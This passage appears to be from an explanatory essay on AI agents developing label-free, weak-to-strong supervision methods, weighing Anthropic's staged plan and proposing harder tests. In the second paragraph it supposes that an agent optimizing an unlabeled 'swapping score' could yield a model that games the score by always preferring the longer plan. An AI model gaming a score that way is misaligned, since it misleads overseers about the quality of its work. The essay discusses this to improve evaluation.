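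Label-free supervision would be most valuable for research that nobody can score, but developing it requires a score. The study by Chen and colleagues leaves out hard-to-supervise work such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, and they write that without benchmarks, automated researchers "have nothing to hill-climb against". If agents develop label-free methods on tasks with known answers, they will select methods that suit those tasks. For example, an agent that optimizes for standard benchmarks has no reason to guard against the distracting features in the stress tests by Canavan and colleagues.

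Agents could instead use an unlabeled signal as the score. For example, the swapping score can be computed for any task that compares two things, including two research plans. But an agent searching for the training method that raised this score most might well produce a student that gets an excellent score by consistently preferring the longer plan.

Anthropic hopes to work around this problem in stages. Agents would first develop weak-to-strong methods on tasks that can be scored. If some of those methods worked across many subjects, developers could use them to train agents to judge work that is harder to score, such as how well a model plans a research project. The plan is reasonable, but its last stage depends on the methods generalizing to a task where nobody can measure whether they have. Researchers can't yet predict generalization well enough to skip that measurement, and they would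 need the method less if they could evaluate the hard task directly.

More demanding tests could still make this last stage less risky. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents work on several subjects at once and then testing their methods on new ones. The datasets that Canavan and colleagues built to make label-free methods fail would be good candidates for such tests. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can judge, with non-experts acting as the overseers, and research projects finished after a model's training data ends. If agents selected a label-free method without access to the experts' answers, and the method then agreed with the experts, that would be better evidence than anything in the two Anthropic studies.
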